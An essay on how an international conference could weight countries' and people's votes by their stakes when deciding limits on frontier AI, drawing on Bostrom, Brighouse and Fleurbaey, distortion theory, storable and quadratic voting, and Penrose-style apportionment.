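Bostrom uses life-years to compare launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with never building it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising the average to about 1,400 years. Launching would raise life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so the risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%. These figures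 count only people alive now.

A simple count of years probably exaggerates the value of very long lives. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss to either double their remaining years or die immediately. So he also tries versions in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, and reaches somewhat more cautious recommendations.

Weighting votes by the life-years each person stands to gain or lose would make the weights depend on estimates of risk, which the parties are sure to dispute. Suppose a successful launch would give 20 more years of life to both an 80-year-old who has 8 left and a 20-year-old who has 60. If the launch had a 30% chance of killing everyone, the older person would gain 11.6 years on average and the younger one would lose 4, so the older person would have almost three times as many votes. At a risk of 50%, the older person would gain 6 years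 on average and the younger one would lose 20, so the younger one would have over three times as many.

Although people in poor countries are younger, Bostrom reports that people in rich countries have more years left on average. If the only issue were a catastrophe that would kill everyone, weighting votes by life-years would therefore give the average person in a rich country slightly more votes than the average person in a poor one.

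### Flourishing and theories of justice

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prefer a broader measure, human flourishing, and want a theory of justice to define it. It would include health and income, as well as people's interest in running their own lives and in having others recognize them as able to do so. Even if a treaty that reserved advanced AI for two countries shortened no one's life, it could mark everyone else as unfit to develop the technology and leave them dependent on those two countries. A measure of flourishing would include these losses, which a count of life-years would miss.

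The drawback is that someone has to decide how much independence is worth compared with a year of good health. The theory of justice can also determine who votes. Berndt Rasmussen shows how to fit stakes to many theories. Under one of them, the goal is to bring as many people as possible above some minimum level of well-being, so each person whom the decision would move across that line gets one vote.

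With the minimum at 50, Mei alone would choose between no limit and the cap, because she would be at 40 with no limit and 55 with the cap, while Grace and Owen would be above 50 either way. Grace alone would choose between the cap and a halt. Owen would never get a vote. Shareholders would presumably object to this theory, and so would anyone well above the minimum who had a lot to lose.

### Giving priority to the worse off

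Brighouse and Fleurbaey build priority for the worse off into their formula for a person's voting weight:

weight = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

Here I(x) and I(y) are how well the person's interests fare under options x and y. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. The function f rises with well-being, but more and more slowly (it is concave), as the square root does.

Suppose a cap would lower a rich person's well-being from 100 to 91 and a poor person's from 25 to 16, a loss of 9 units each. Without f, each would get 9 votes. With f as the square root, the rich person gets 10 − 9.54 = 0.46 and the poor person gets 5 − 4 = 1, so the poor person has slightly more than twice the weight. If f were the logarithm, another concave function, the poor person would have nearly five times the weight. The formula allows any finite degree of priority, so the degree has to come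 from the theory of justice.

If people vote for their own interests, the option with the highest total of f(I) wins under these weights, because supporters' votes add up to their gain in f(I) and opponents' votes add up to their loss. An option can therefore win even if it lowers the plain sum of well-being. For example, a limit that raised the poor person from 16 to 25 and lowered the rich person from 100 to 85 would pass by 1 to 0.78, although their combined well-being would fall by 6 units.

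Priority for the worse off is separate from the fact that money does more for the poor. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a hundred-dollar bill, which would usually benefit a poor person more than a rich one. If the rich person had run out of cash and needed a taxi home, so that both would benefit equally, someone who gives priority to the worse off would still prefer to give the bill to the poor person. If a conference measured losses in money, f would have to account for both this priority and the greater benefit of money to the poor, and nobody could tell how much weight came from each.

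The formula also has the awkward result of giving the rich person more weight than the poor person in a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If death counted as 0, the rich person would fall from 100 to 0 and the poor person from 25 to 0, so with the square root their weights would be 10 and 5. A more concave f would narrow the gap but not remove it, because the fall from 100 to 0 includes the whole fall from 25 to 0. To give both the same vote on a risk to their lives, the conference would have to decide separately that each death counts the same.

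Giving priority to the worse off would also require deciding what makes someone worse off. On one view, people with little time left are worse off, so the old, who gain most from launching superintelligence early, would get extra weight. On another, a full life is about seventy years, and people who die sooner are worse off. That would give extra weight to the young, who have more reason to wait. Bostrom rejects the second view, partly because old people often put a high value on living longer. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

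### The objections of Angell and Huseby

Angell and Huseby would measure a stake by how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how strongly it affects them and how important they are to the person. They reject weights based on social justice, and argue that giving extra weight to people whom society has treated unjustly may not even help those people.

A disadvantaged voter with mistaken ideas about justice might use his extra votes to elect a politician whose policies make him poorer. He would then get more votes at the next election and might re-elect her. A better-off voter can make the same mistake, but without the extra votes. In a vote on an AI limit, people in a poor country might vote against it because they expect cheap medicine, and instead suffer most of the harm.

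Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that people may misjudge their interests, and hope that well-designed public discussion will help. Berndt Rasmussen shows that in a large electorate the rule will almost certainly pick the better option despite many mistakes, if votes are, on average, somewhat more likely than chance to be right and voters' errors are not too closely linked. She also shows that people who vote for the common good instead of their own interests do no harm, because they only add votes to the better option. But people who vote for the good of a smaller group, such as their family, can change the result for the worse. Both conditions seem doubtful for a global vote on AI, since one broadcaster could mislead a whole country and governments often vote with their allies.

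The other objection concerns who chooses the theory of justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and Angell and Huseby think people should settle that disagreement democratically. The formula uses one answer to set the weights before anyone votes, so even people who agree with that answer have had no say in adopting it. And if everyone agreed about justice, there would be much less need to vote.

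This is a strong objection to a treaty that used the square root. But Angell and Huseby can't avoid moral judgments either, since they exclude interests in harming others and give more weight to the autonomy of people who have little of it. One person, one vote also rests on a contested judgment about whom to include. The choice of f is more open to attack because it is so precise and so few people would understand it.

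Angell and Huseby also claim that the formula gives absurd results. In their example, person A's life plans depend heavily on a decision, but A is exactly as well off as justice requires. Person B is barely affected but slightly worse off than he should be. They say B would have the larger stake, and that the two would have equal stakes if they were equally well off.

The formula does not seem to produce either result. Suppose A would fall from 100 to 64 and B from 81 to 80. With the square root, A's stake is 10 − 8 = 2 and B's is about 0.06, so A has roughly 36 times the weight. No other choice of f could give B more weight than A, because the range of A's fall includes all of B's. If both started at 100 and B fell to 99, A would have about 40 times the weight. Angell and Huseby define a stake as the distance between a person's present position and what justice entitles them to, but the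 formula compares the person's position under the two options.

They do have a point about less extreme cases. If A fell from 100 to 81 and B from 16 to 8, A would lose 19 units and B only 8, but B would have the larger vote, by 1.17 to 1. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would welcome this as priority for someone much worse off. Angell and Huseby think people should correct injustice, but not through voting weights.

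### What a negotiator could defend in public

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let differences in competence affect people's power only if officials can measure those differences in "publicly defensible ways", such as an age limit for children. The same test makes sense for stakes, because a negotiator has to explain the weights to people who will lose the vote, and few of them will accept weights based on the other side's theory of justice.

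The easiest rule to defend would count every death equally, regardless of age or income. Illness could count in years of healthy life lost, and lost earnings as a share of a person's income. Strong feelings and total wealth would not count. Berndt Rasmussen thinks that people who disagree about theories may still agree enough about what makes a life go well to settle who has a stake. Dependence on foreign AI companies is much harder to measure, and a guaranteed right to use their systems on equal terms might protect people better than an arbitrary number of votes.

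Priority weighting is probably not worth including in a treaty. The drafters could not give a finance minister a good reason for choosing the square root over the logarithm, although the choice could more than double a poor person's relative weight. Counting lost earnings as a share of income already gives the poor much of the extra weight that priority weighting is meant to give them. The treaty could help the poor further by directly providing money or access to technology.

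The conference could also sort stakes into a few broad bands instead of assigning them exact values. Suppose a stake of up to 5 units earned one vote and anything larger earned ten. Two of the three decisions involving Grace, Owen and Mei would have the same result as before. In the third, having no limit would beat the cap 11 to 10, because Owen and Mei would have the same number of votes. Together, the three would lose 4 units out of 194, which may be acceptable in exchange for weights that people can understand.

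## Estimating stakes when risks are disputed and the parties can exaggerate

Even sorting stakes into broad bands requires estimating how much different people could gain or lose. That is hard for frontier AI because its largest effects may never happen, and because the governments that supply the estimates could gain votes by exaggerating their stakes.

### Actual, probable and possible effects

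Goodin argued in 2007 that a rule giving votes only to people whom a decision actually affects is self-defeating. Lagerspetz illustrates the point with a project that would change only A's situation if it went ahead and only B's if it didn't. Under the rule, A alone should vote if the project goes ahead and B alone if it doesn't, so nobody can list the voters until the vote is over.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this problem by defining a stake as the difference between two options, which gives both A and B a stake from the start. But they still need a way to count effects that might not happen. Goodin's answer was to include everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. Since people could always spend a dollar or an hour on something else, almost any decision could affect almost anyone. He accepted that this is a reason to "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually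 everywhere in the world", but admitted that this was not feasible and asked which practical arrangements would come closest.

Lagerspetz replies that "closest" has no clear meaning here. If the whole world can't vote on some local matter, it doesn't follow that a country should decide it rather than a town, because the reasons against a world vote may also count against a national one.

Weighting effects by their probability gives a better answer. An expected stake is the size of a possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 40 years of life counts the same as a certain loss of 21 minutes, so someone with a remote connection to a decision gets almost no say in it. This also gives "closest" a meaning, at least on paper, since an electorate comes closer to the ideal as its members hold a larger share of everyone's expected stakes.

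Goodin's later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), also treats being affected as a matter of degree. He argues that living near one another was only ever a rough sign of how frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain people's interactions were, and that distant people now often interact in the same ways. Frequency is a poor guide to stakes in frontier AI because a system might harm someone only once. Goodin recognizes that a single unlikely encounter with an oncologist can matter more than years of dealings with neighbors.

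A drawback of weighting by probability is that tiny stakes add up. Suppose the 6 million people of Denmark have an average stake of 1 unit in how Danish hospitals use a chatbot. If officials credited each of the other 8.2 billion people with a stake of 0.001, foreigners would outvote the Danes by 8.2 million to 6 million. Nobody could tell a stake of 0.001 from a stake of zero, so the result would depend on guesswork.

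A minimum stake for voting would protect Danes from outsiders' votes on a hospital chatbot in Denmark, but it could also bar everyone from voting on extinction risks. An AI limit that cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about two weeks of life to someone with 40 years left. If the minimum were a month, nobody would qualify to vote on that limit, although it would save about 8 million lives on average. It seems better to require evidence that a decision could affect outsiders than to require a minimum stake. Outsiders would get a vote if someone could explain how the decision might affect them, which is easy for extinction and hard for the Danish chatbot.

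### Disputed forecasts

People's stakes in a limit depend on how much it would reduce the danger, not on how large the danger is. If the chance of a fatal catastrophe is 10% without a limit and 9% with it, someone with 40 years left has an expected stake of 0.4 years, or about five months. Using the 10% alone would give 4 years. Researchers who survey experts usually ask about the total danger, so even if the parties agreed on a forecast, they would still argue about how well the limit would work.

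However, there is no agreed forecast. Some AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad well below 1%, and others put it above 50%. There are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. Forecasters also answer different questions. Some consider only extinction, while others include lesser disasters. Some assume that companies will build superintelligence, while others allow for the chance that they won't.

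If extinction were the only issue, this disagreement would not affect anyone's share of the votes, because doubling the probability would double everyone's stake. It matters once people also differ in how much they would lose from a limit. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and a limit would remove the danger completely but delay new medical systems. Because of the delay, the average person would lose 0.2 years of healthy life in a rich country and 2 years in a country with few doctors. The table gives each person's net stake, the difference between their gains and losses.

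| Chance of catastrophe without the limit | Person in the rich country | Person in the country with few doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 years, for the limit | 1.6 years, against it |
| 5% | 1.8 years, for the limit | 0 |
| 10% | 3.8 years, for the limit | 2 years, for the limit |

At 1%, the person in the country with few doctors gets eight times as many votes as the other person. At 10%, this person gets about half as many. At 5%, they get none, which is hard to accept because they have 2 years to gain and 2 to lose.

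Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with letting people vote on conflicting beliefs about the consequences, as long as the beliefs are reasonably informed. But people's own forecasts shouldn't also determine how many votes they get. If they did, someone who put the danger at 50% would have 50 times the weight of someone who put it at 1%, other things equal, and people could get more votes by overstating the danger, without penalty. Everyone's weight therefore has to be based on the same forecast, or the same range of forecasts.

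*The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which also weights people's say by their stakes, recommends checking whether a result holds under other plausible measures of the stakes and listing the dangers the measure leaves out. The table fails this test because neither person has the larger stake under all three forecasts. Unequal votes between these two people would be hard to defend on this evidence, so equal votes are a sensible default.

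### Country data as stand-ins for stakes

Nobody can measure the stakes of 8 billion people one by one, so a conference would probably rely on national statistics. The table lists five kinds it might use.

| Data | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs exposed to AI | How much of a country's work AI could do or help with | Whether workers would gain or lose, and any harm outside work |
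| AI readiness | Networks, skills and laws that help a country adopt AI | Harm from systems that other countries run |
| Internet access | Who can use AI services directly | Indirect effects, and people who will go online later |
| Health | Illness and early death that better medicine might prevent | Whether new medical systems would reach patients |
| Age structure | How many people are young or old | How long people of each age can expect to live |

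Researchers usually estimate job exposure by rating how many of the tasks in each occupation AI could perform. A high rating for translators doesn't show whether they will lose their jobs or earn more by working faster. Exposure also tends to be higher where many people work in offices, so weighting votes by exposure alone would favor rich countries.

Readiness scores are even harder to interpret, because a country that is ready for AI may have more to lose from a cap on training, but an unprepared country may be less able to cope with an AI-assisted attack. Giving more votes to countries with high scores would favor those that already benefit from AI, while favoring low scores would reward governments for neglecting their networks and schools. Internet access is also a poor measure of stakes, since a person in rural Chad who never uses a chatbot could still die in an epidemic that someone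 created with AI.

Health data are the most useful of the five for estimating medical benefits, but they show only the maximum people could gain. If a clinic has no electricity or medicines, a better diagnostic system may do little for its patients, so a cap that delays it may do them little harm. Age structure can also mislead. The median age is about 15 in Niger and nearly 50 in Japan, yet Bostrom reports that the average person in a rich country has more years left.

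None of these figures measures exposure to a worldwide catastrophe, and national averages hide groups in rich countries who face only the risks. Combining the five into one index would also let a diplomat search for the mix that gave her country the most votes. It would be safer to use the data to sort people into bands on a particular question, for example by using health data when a limit would delay medical systems.

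### How much a rough estimate is worth

Rough estimates can still be far better than none. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang start from a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over allowing taller buildings to make housing more affordable. They imagine a referendum in which 10% of residents are renters who might lose their homes and 90% are homeowners worried about property values. Each renter would gain 100 units if the proposal passed, and each homeowner would gain 1 if it failed.

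With equal votes, the proposal fails 90 to 10, which produces 90 units of benefit for every 100 residents instead of the 1,000 that passing it would have produced. If votes are weighted by stakes, the proposal passes.

Flanigan and colleagues measure a voting rule by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best option's total benefit to the winner's. Without information about stakes, any rule that doesn't use chance has unlimited distortion. If each renter had a million units at stake, for example, the votes would be the same, but the loss would be 10,000 times larger.

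Weighting votes by stakes limits how far the winner can fall short of the best option. Suppose each person votes for one of m options, with a weight equal to the gap between their best and worst outcomes. The best option can then be at most m times as good as the winner, because the winner must have at least 1/m of the weighted votes, everyone who voted for it gets all they had at stake, and no option could give people more than the total of all their stakes. Flanigan and colleagues also prove that no rule without randomness can guarantee a ratio below m − 1, however it uses the stakes.

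The loss can come close to this ceiling. Suppose 100 delegates, each with a stake of 1, choose among no limit, a cap and a halt. No limit is the favorite of 34 delegates, the cap of 33 and the halt of 33. Delegates value their favorite at 1 and the other options at 0, except that those who don't favor the cap value it at 0.99. No limit wins with 34 votes and a total benefit of 34, although the cap would have produced about 99. Separate votes on each pair of options, with new weights each time, would have chosen the cap.

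If officials overestimate some people's stakes relative to other people's by up to a factor of δ, the worst-case loss grows by at most that factor. An error that changes everyone's stakes by the same factor has no effect. In the housing example, if officials put each renter's stake at 10 instead of 100, the proposal still passes, by 100 to 90. They would have to underestimate the renters' stakes more than elevenfold to change the result.

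For AI limits, though, the factor may be very large. If people in one country could lose anything from a week to two years of healthy life because of a delay in medical systems, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, and the guarantee would be worth little. The guarantee fails completely when gains and losses appear to cancel out. In the table of forecasts, if officials wrongly settled on 5%, a person whose true net stake was 1.6 years would get no votes, an error that no finite factor can describe.

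*Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) also finds that knowing how strongly people prefer an option helps. It models voters and two candidates as points in a space, where a candidate is worse for a voter the farther away it is. A simple majority can choose a candidate whose total distance from the voters is three times the lowest possible. Knowing the exact strength of each voter's preference reduces that to about 1.4 times.

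Flanigan and colleagues show that information about stakes does not improve the worst-case performance of any deterministic voting rule that can elect an option nobody ranks first. Most popular rules based on rankings are of this kind. For example, suppose delegates give 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second, 1 to their third and 0 to their last. Half rank "no limit" first and "halt" last, the other half do the reverse, and all of them rank "weak cap" second and "strict cap" third. The weak cap wins with an average of 2 points, against 1.5 each for no limit and a halt, although nobody ranks it first.

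The weak cap would be a good compromise if everyone found it nearly as good as their first choice. If everyone found it worthless, the rankings and stakes would be the same, so weighting couldn't help. Flanigan and colleagues note that this is a worst case and that winners under such rules may often be many people's first choice. But treaty negotiators often look for a text that everyone can accept, even if nobody loves it, so the warning seems relevant to them.

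Rules that use chance can do better, with a worst-case loss that grows roughly with the square root of m, but governments seem unlikely to settle an AI limit by lottery.

### Making voters reveal their stakes

A conference could let voters show their stakes by choosing where to use a limited supply of votes, instead of trying to estimate those stakes. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, study a system that gives each voter a stock of votes to use over a series of yes-or-no decisions. A minority can save its votes for the issues it cares about most and win some of them. Casella and colleagues find that this can strengthen minorities without reducing the total benefit or treating any voter differently.

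People seem to use such systems as intended. In *Egalitarian vs. proportional voting in various contexts*, Dimdins, Montgomery and Norell (2011) asked 30 psychology students in Stockholm to vote on ten local issues. The students' votes matched the importance they gave each issue more closely when they could move votes between issues than when they had one vote per issue. However, the result on every issue was the same under both systems. The referendum was also simulated, so the students had little reason to bluff.

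Governments would have more reason to exaggerate their stakes. Storable votes also need a series of decisions, and a conference might vote on a training limit only once. If it voted repeatedly, a government that had used all its votes on an early cap could have none left when a more dangerous system appeared.

*Balanced Voting* (Gersbach and Wickramage, 2015) proposes a method for two linked decisions. People vote first on a general direction and then on its details. Only those who abstained from the first vote or lost it may take part in the second. People who care strongly about the direction therefore vote in the first round, and the others wait for the second. In the paper's model, this method produces more total benefit than simple majority voting or storable votes if the electorate is large enough.

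The model assumes that each person is equally likely to favor either direction, independently of everyone else, which is untrue of allied governments. The method would also work badly for an AI limit. If a conference voted for a limit, the governments that had opposed it would help choose its terms while its supporters sat out, and the opponents could pick the weakest version on offer.

A milder version would let the winners vote again with reduced weight. Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026), in *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, show how this can give voters a reason to vote insincerely. In their example, four of five voters gain from a first project, one of them by only 0.1, and winners keep 0.6 of a vote in the second round. The project passes 4 to 1 if everyone votes honestly. If the voter who gains 0.1 votes against it, it still passes 3 to 2, and that voter keeps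 a full vote for the second round.

### Budgets of votes and votes for sale

Flanigan and colleagues suggest holding several votes at once and giving everyone the same budget of voting weight to divide among them. The squares of a voter's weights may add up to no more than 1. Each additional bit of weight on an issue therefore uses more of the budget than the last, so voters do best by spreading their weight in proportion to their stakes. A voter with stakes of 3 and 4 in two issues would put 0.6 on the first and 0.8 on the second. If the weights themselves had to add up to 1, someone who cared slightly more about one issue would put everything on it.

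But this budget doesn't reflect differences in overall stakes, and neither do the equal totals that Goodin and Tanasoca propose. A voter with stakes of 30 and 40 would also choose 0.6 and 0.8. Flanigan and colleagues propose choosing the issues so that everyone's total stakes are similar. A city might pair a vote on public transit, which matters most to people without cars, with a vote on where to fix potholes, which matters most to drivers. A conference could pair a training cap with a vote on access to medical AI, but finding a balanced set for nearly 200 countries would be much harder, and governments would fight over which issues to include.

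The method also assumes that voters are honest about their favorite option and don't know how others will vote. Governments often know this quite well, and would move their voting weight to whichever vote looked close.

Governments could also trade votes. Suppose one cares only about a training cap and another only about access to chips. Acting alone, each would put a weight of 1 on its own issue. If each agreed to put 0.71 on both issues, each issue would get a total of 1.41. Such a deal could still reflect real stakes, but it favors governments with reliable allies, whether or not their people have more to lose.

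Quadratic voting, which Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed, also makes each extra vote more expensive. In its original form, voters buy votes with money, and the price is the square of the number they buy, so 3 votes cost 9 units and 10 cost 100. Flanigan and colleagues object, as one could to any sale of votes, that poorer people need the money more. The number of votes someone buys depends on their stake divided by what money is worth to them. If a poorer country had a stake of 30 and a richer one a stake of 10, but money mattered 15 times as much to the poorer country, the richer country would buy five times as many votes.

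Allies could also exploit the pricing. One government would pay 100 units for 10 votes, but five allied governments could buy 2 votes each for a total of 20 units. Giving every country free credits to spend on votes would remove the direct advantage of wealth, but it would bring back the problem of equal budgets. Rich governments could also still offer loans or weapons in return for a poor country's credits.

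A poor country might sell its votes for debt relief because it needed the money, even if its people had much to lose from AI. The minister who agreed to the deal might also gain more from it than the country's people would. So these methods seem better for finding which issues matter most to a country than for comparing stakes between countries.

### Who could measure stakes and detect exaggeration

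Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are fixed, voters have no more reason to vote insincerely than under ordinary majority rule. In a choice between two options, their best strategy is to vote for the one they prefer. Parties are tempted to exaggerate their stakes earlier, when officials set the weights, so those officials should not represent governments that stand to gain votes.

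Several bodies could share the work of estimating stakes. The UN's scientific panel on AI could publish a single range of risk estimates for all countries, and international health and statistical agencies could supply data on illness, income and age. Separate auditors could check any claims governments added. Frontier states would still hold much of the evidence about what their companies' systems can do, and many poor countries would need paid help to document their stakes.

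Publishing the estimates might also make unequal votes easier to accept. In a second experiment, Dimdins and colleagues asked 102 students in Latvia to judge different ways of voting on an imaginary building project. The students viewed votes based on stakes more favorably when they had more information about what each group stood to gain or lose.

Auditors could look for several signs of inflated claims:

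- A government tells the conference that a cap would ruin its economy but tells its own parliament or investors that the effect would be small.
- It uses a high estimate of risk for its own people and a low one for everyone else.
- Its claimed losses jump after the conference announces how it will calculate votes.
- Several governments each claim most of the same future market, so that their claims add up to more than the whole.
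- It lists only effects in one direction. A country that would lose 10 units from a cap and gain 8 has a net stake of 2, but it could claim five times as many votes by leaving out the gain.

None of these proves dishonesty, since estimates can change for good reasons and ministries often disagree. Auditors could ask the country to explain, and use their own estimate if it doesn't. They should not punish a country by taking away its votes, because its people have the same stakes whether or not their government exaggerates.

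## Turning stakes into votes

Weighting each vote by the voter's stake is guaranteed to pick the better of two options only under certain assumptions. Some of these would be hard to meet in a vote on an AI limit, because governments would vote on behalf of whole populations and a few could pressure the others.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose people choose between options x and y. Write v(x) for f(I(x)), a person's well-being under x after the function f has given priority to the worse off. Each person's vote weighs |v(x) − v(y)|, and everyone votes for the option that is better for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that x then wins exactly when the total of everyone's v(x) is greater than the total of everyone's v(y). The proof takes four steps:

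1. A person who does better under x votes for it with a weight of v(x) − v(y), which is what that person gains if x wins.
2. The votes for x therefore add up to the total gain of everyone who does better under x.
3. In the same way, the votes for y add up to the total loss that x would cause to everyone who does better under y.
4. So x wins when the gains are larger than the losses, which is the same as saying that x has the higher total.

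When people vote on more than two options a pair at a time, the results follow the order of the totals if votes are reweighted for each pair, but may not if votes are equal. Suppose Lena, Tomas and Ravi are choosing between no limit on AI training, a cap and a halt. Lena wants new medicines soon. Tomas fears an accident but would use some of the products. Ravi is wary of AI, but he dislikes the cap most because only large companies could meet its terms. The table shows v for each of them.

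| | No limit | Cap | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Tomas | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Ravi | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 15 |

With one vote each, no limit beats the cap, the cap beats a halt, and a halt beats no limit, all by 2 to 1. This is a voting cycle, or Condorcet paradox, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Weighting votes by stakes removes the cycle: the cap beats no limit 8 to 2 and beats a halt 10 to 2, and no limit beats a halt 8 to 6. Each margin equals the difference between the two options' totals.

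Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain that cycles arise because a different majority forms at each step, and some of those majorities have little at stake. Here Lena and Ravi, who would each lose 1 unit from the cap, outvote Tomas, who would gain 8.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

The weights have to be recalculated for each pair of options. If the conference gave each person one fixed weight, equal to their largest stake, Lena and Tomas would have 8 votes each and Ravi would have 2. The cap would then beat a halt 16 to 2, a halt would beat no limit 10 to 8, and no limit would beat the cap 10 to 8, so the cycle would return.

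Well-being also has to be measured in the same units for everyone. If officials measured Lena's on a scale ten times as large, her preferences would be the same, but having no limit would beat the cap 11 to 8. Errors in estimating stakes can change results in the same way. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that the theorem depends on comparing people's well-being, and that theorists already knew such comparisons could remove voting paradoxes. Their contribution is to build the comparisons into the votes.

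If Tomas misjudged his interests and voted against the cap, it would lose 10 to 0. If he had no vote, it would lose 2 to 0, and the winning option would be better for Lena and Ravi but not for the three of them together. A body that leaves out people with large stakes can therefore apply the rule correctly and still make a bad choice.

Finally, the theorem applies to decisions made by simple majority. Having no limit is better for the three people overall than a halt, but it gets only 57% of the weighted votes when the two are compared. If a halt were already in force and lifting it took two thirds of the weighted votes, the halt would continue.

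### Why vote if the stakes are known

As Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out, officials who know how large people's stakes are still need a vote to learn which outcome those people favor. Suppose a limit would delay AI systems that do office work. It would plainly matter more to each of 1,000 office clerks than to each of 2,000 farmers, so officials give each clerk's vote a weight of 5 and each farmer's a weight of 1. Some clerks want to keep their jobs and others want to be rid of dull work, and officials can't tell how many there are of each. If 700 clerks and 200 farmers vote for the limit, it passes by 3,700 to 3,300, but it would fail if 100 of those clerks changed sides.

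This reason for voting is weaker when officials calculate a net stake, as they would for a person who gains safety from a cap but loses medical care. Subtracting the loss from the gain shows which is larger, so the officials already have a view about whether the cap benefits that person. A vote is still a useful check on that view. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also think people should represent themselves whenever possible, which is a reason to ask them even when the answer seems obvious.

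Weighting votes is also harder if the size of a person's stake depends on whether they would gain or lose. Suppose each of 60 people would either gain 2 units from a limit or lose 10, and only they know which. If officials gave everyone a weight of 6, the average of the two stakes, and people voted 48 to 12 for the limit, it would pass by 288 to 72, even though its supporters would gain only 96 units in total and its opponents would lose 120.

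The conference could solve this by giving each vote for the limit a weight of 2 and each vote against it a weight of 10. Nobody would have a reason to vote insincerely, because casting a heavier vote for an option they oppose would only make that option more likely to win. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, derive a rule of this kind for countries, with one weight for a country's yes vote and another for its no vote.

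### Weight and power

A voter's weight is the number of votes they hold, and their voting power is how often those votes can change the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a voter with one vote facing three others with two each, where four of the seven votes are needed to win. Any two of the larger voters have four votes between them, while one of them and the small voter have only three, so the small voter never changes the result.

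Luxembourg, too, had one vote in the European Community's council from 1958 to 1972 but could never affect a weighted vote, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power*. A proposal needed 12 votes and the other five members each had an even number, so their votes could never total 11 and leave Luxembourg to decide. A member with fewer votes can also have as much power as larger ones. In an example from Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, three members with 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes have equal power because any two of them form a majority.

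The Banzhaf index measures power by counting swings. A voter has one swing for each way the others can vote that leaves the result up to that voter. The index is the voter's share of all the swings in the council. Dividing a voter's swings by the number of ways the others can vote gives a related measure, the voter's chance of deciding the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin.

Suppose states A, B, C and D hold 52%, 20%, 16% and 12% of the votes, and a majority wins. The other three states can divide in eight ways, and A decides the result in all eight. B, C and D have no swings because A's side always wins, so A's index is 100% and theirs are zero, although together they hold 48% of the votes. If A had 48% and the others shared the remaining 52% in similar proportions, A would win with any one ally and lose to all three together. A would then have six swings and each of the others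 two, so losing four percentage points of the votes would halve A's index to 50% and raise each of the others' to about 17%.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude from the theorem that weights, not power, should be proportional to stakes. In their example, if the stakes really are 2, 2, 2 and 1, the voter with the smallest stake never decides the outcome, because any two of the larger stakes outweigh the other two stakes combined. They add that the gap between weight and power matters little in a large electorate, and that in a small one nobody can divide power finely. With two voters, for example, either one has full control or both have equal power.

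This is a good defense of the results, but it conflicts with their claim that everyone with a positive stake should have some power, because the small voter has a stake and no power. Over a series of votes with different stakes, this voter might sometimes be decisive, but that helps little if the council votes on a training limit only once.

A's total control raises a similar question. If A's people had 52% of the stakes and were all on the same side, the theorem would justify A's victory every time. In *Optimal Apportionment*, Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012) argue that over many decisions it would be better to let the small states win occasionally, because another win means less to people who always win. With 52% of the votes, A gets its way every time, and the others get theirs only when they happen to agree with A, which is half the time. With 48%, A gets its way 87.5% of the time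 and the others 62.5%. If A also had 52% of the population, cutting its votes to 48% would be worthwhile as long as another win meant at least about 8% less to people who always win than to people who win half the time. The argument suits a body that makes many decisions of similar importance. It is hard to apply to a single vote on a catastrophic risk, since there may be no later votes to even things out.

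### When governments vote for whole populations

The theorem assumes that people cast their own votes. A government usually casts all of its country's votes the same way, even if its people are divided. Suppose everyone has the same stake. A country of 60 million people favors a limit by 31 million to 29 million, and a country of 40 million opposes it by 35 million to 5 million. The limit passes 60 to 40, although 64 million of the 100 million people are against it. If each government split its votes in proportion to its people's views, the limit would fail 64 to 36.

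If governments won't split their votes, the weights can take account of division within countries. In 1946, the statistician Lionel Penrose proposed a way to do this that would give every citizen in the world the same chance of deciding a result. A citizen decides a yes-or-no vote in their own country only if everyone else there ties. If people vote independently, as if tossing coins, the chance of such a tie is about 1 in 1,250 in a country of 1 million and 1 in 12,500 in a country of 100 million. Each citizen of the larger country has a tenth of the chance, so its government needs 10 times the power to make up for this, although it has 100 times as many people. Penrose therefore proposed making a state's power proportional to the square root of its population.

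Barberà and Jackson look for the voting weights that produce the largest total benefit. They conclude that a state's vote should be weighted by the net benefit its people can expect if the decision goes the way the state voted. If 62% of a country's people agree with their government's vote and 38% disagree, with equal stakes, the net benefit is equivalent to the stakes of 24% of the population. If stakes differ between countries, the weight is roughly the number of people times their average stake times the usual margin between the two sides.

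In their main example, two countries have one person each and a third has three. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the third country decides everything, even when only two of its people favor a result and the other three people in the example oppose it. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which work like one vote per country. They raise the expected total benefit from 1.5 to 1.75, counting 1 for each person who favors the result and −1 for each who opposes it.

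The best weights depend on how opinion forms. If everyone votes independently, majorities are small relative to the population, and Barberà and Jackson find that large countries should have weights proportional to the square root of their population. If instead every country contains the same number of groups, such as farmers or union members, and each group votes together, a country twice as large has groups twice as large. The expected surplus then rises in proportion to population, and so should the weight.

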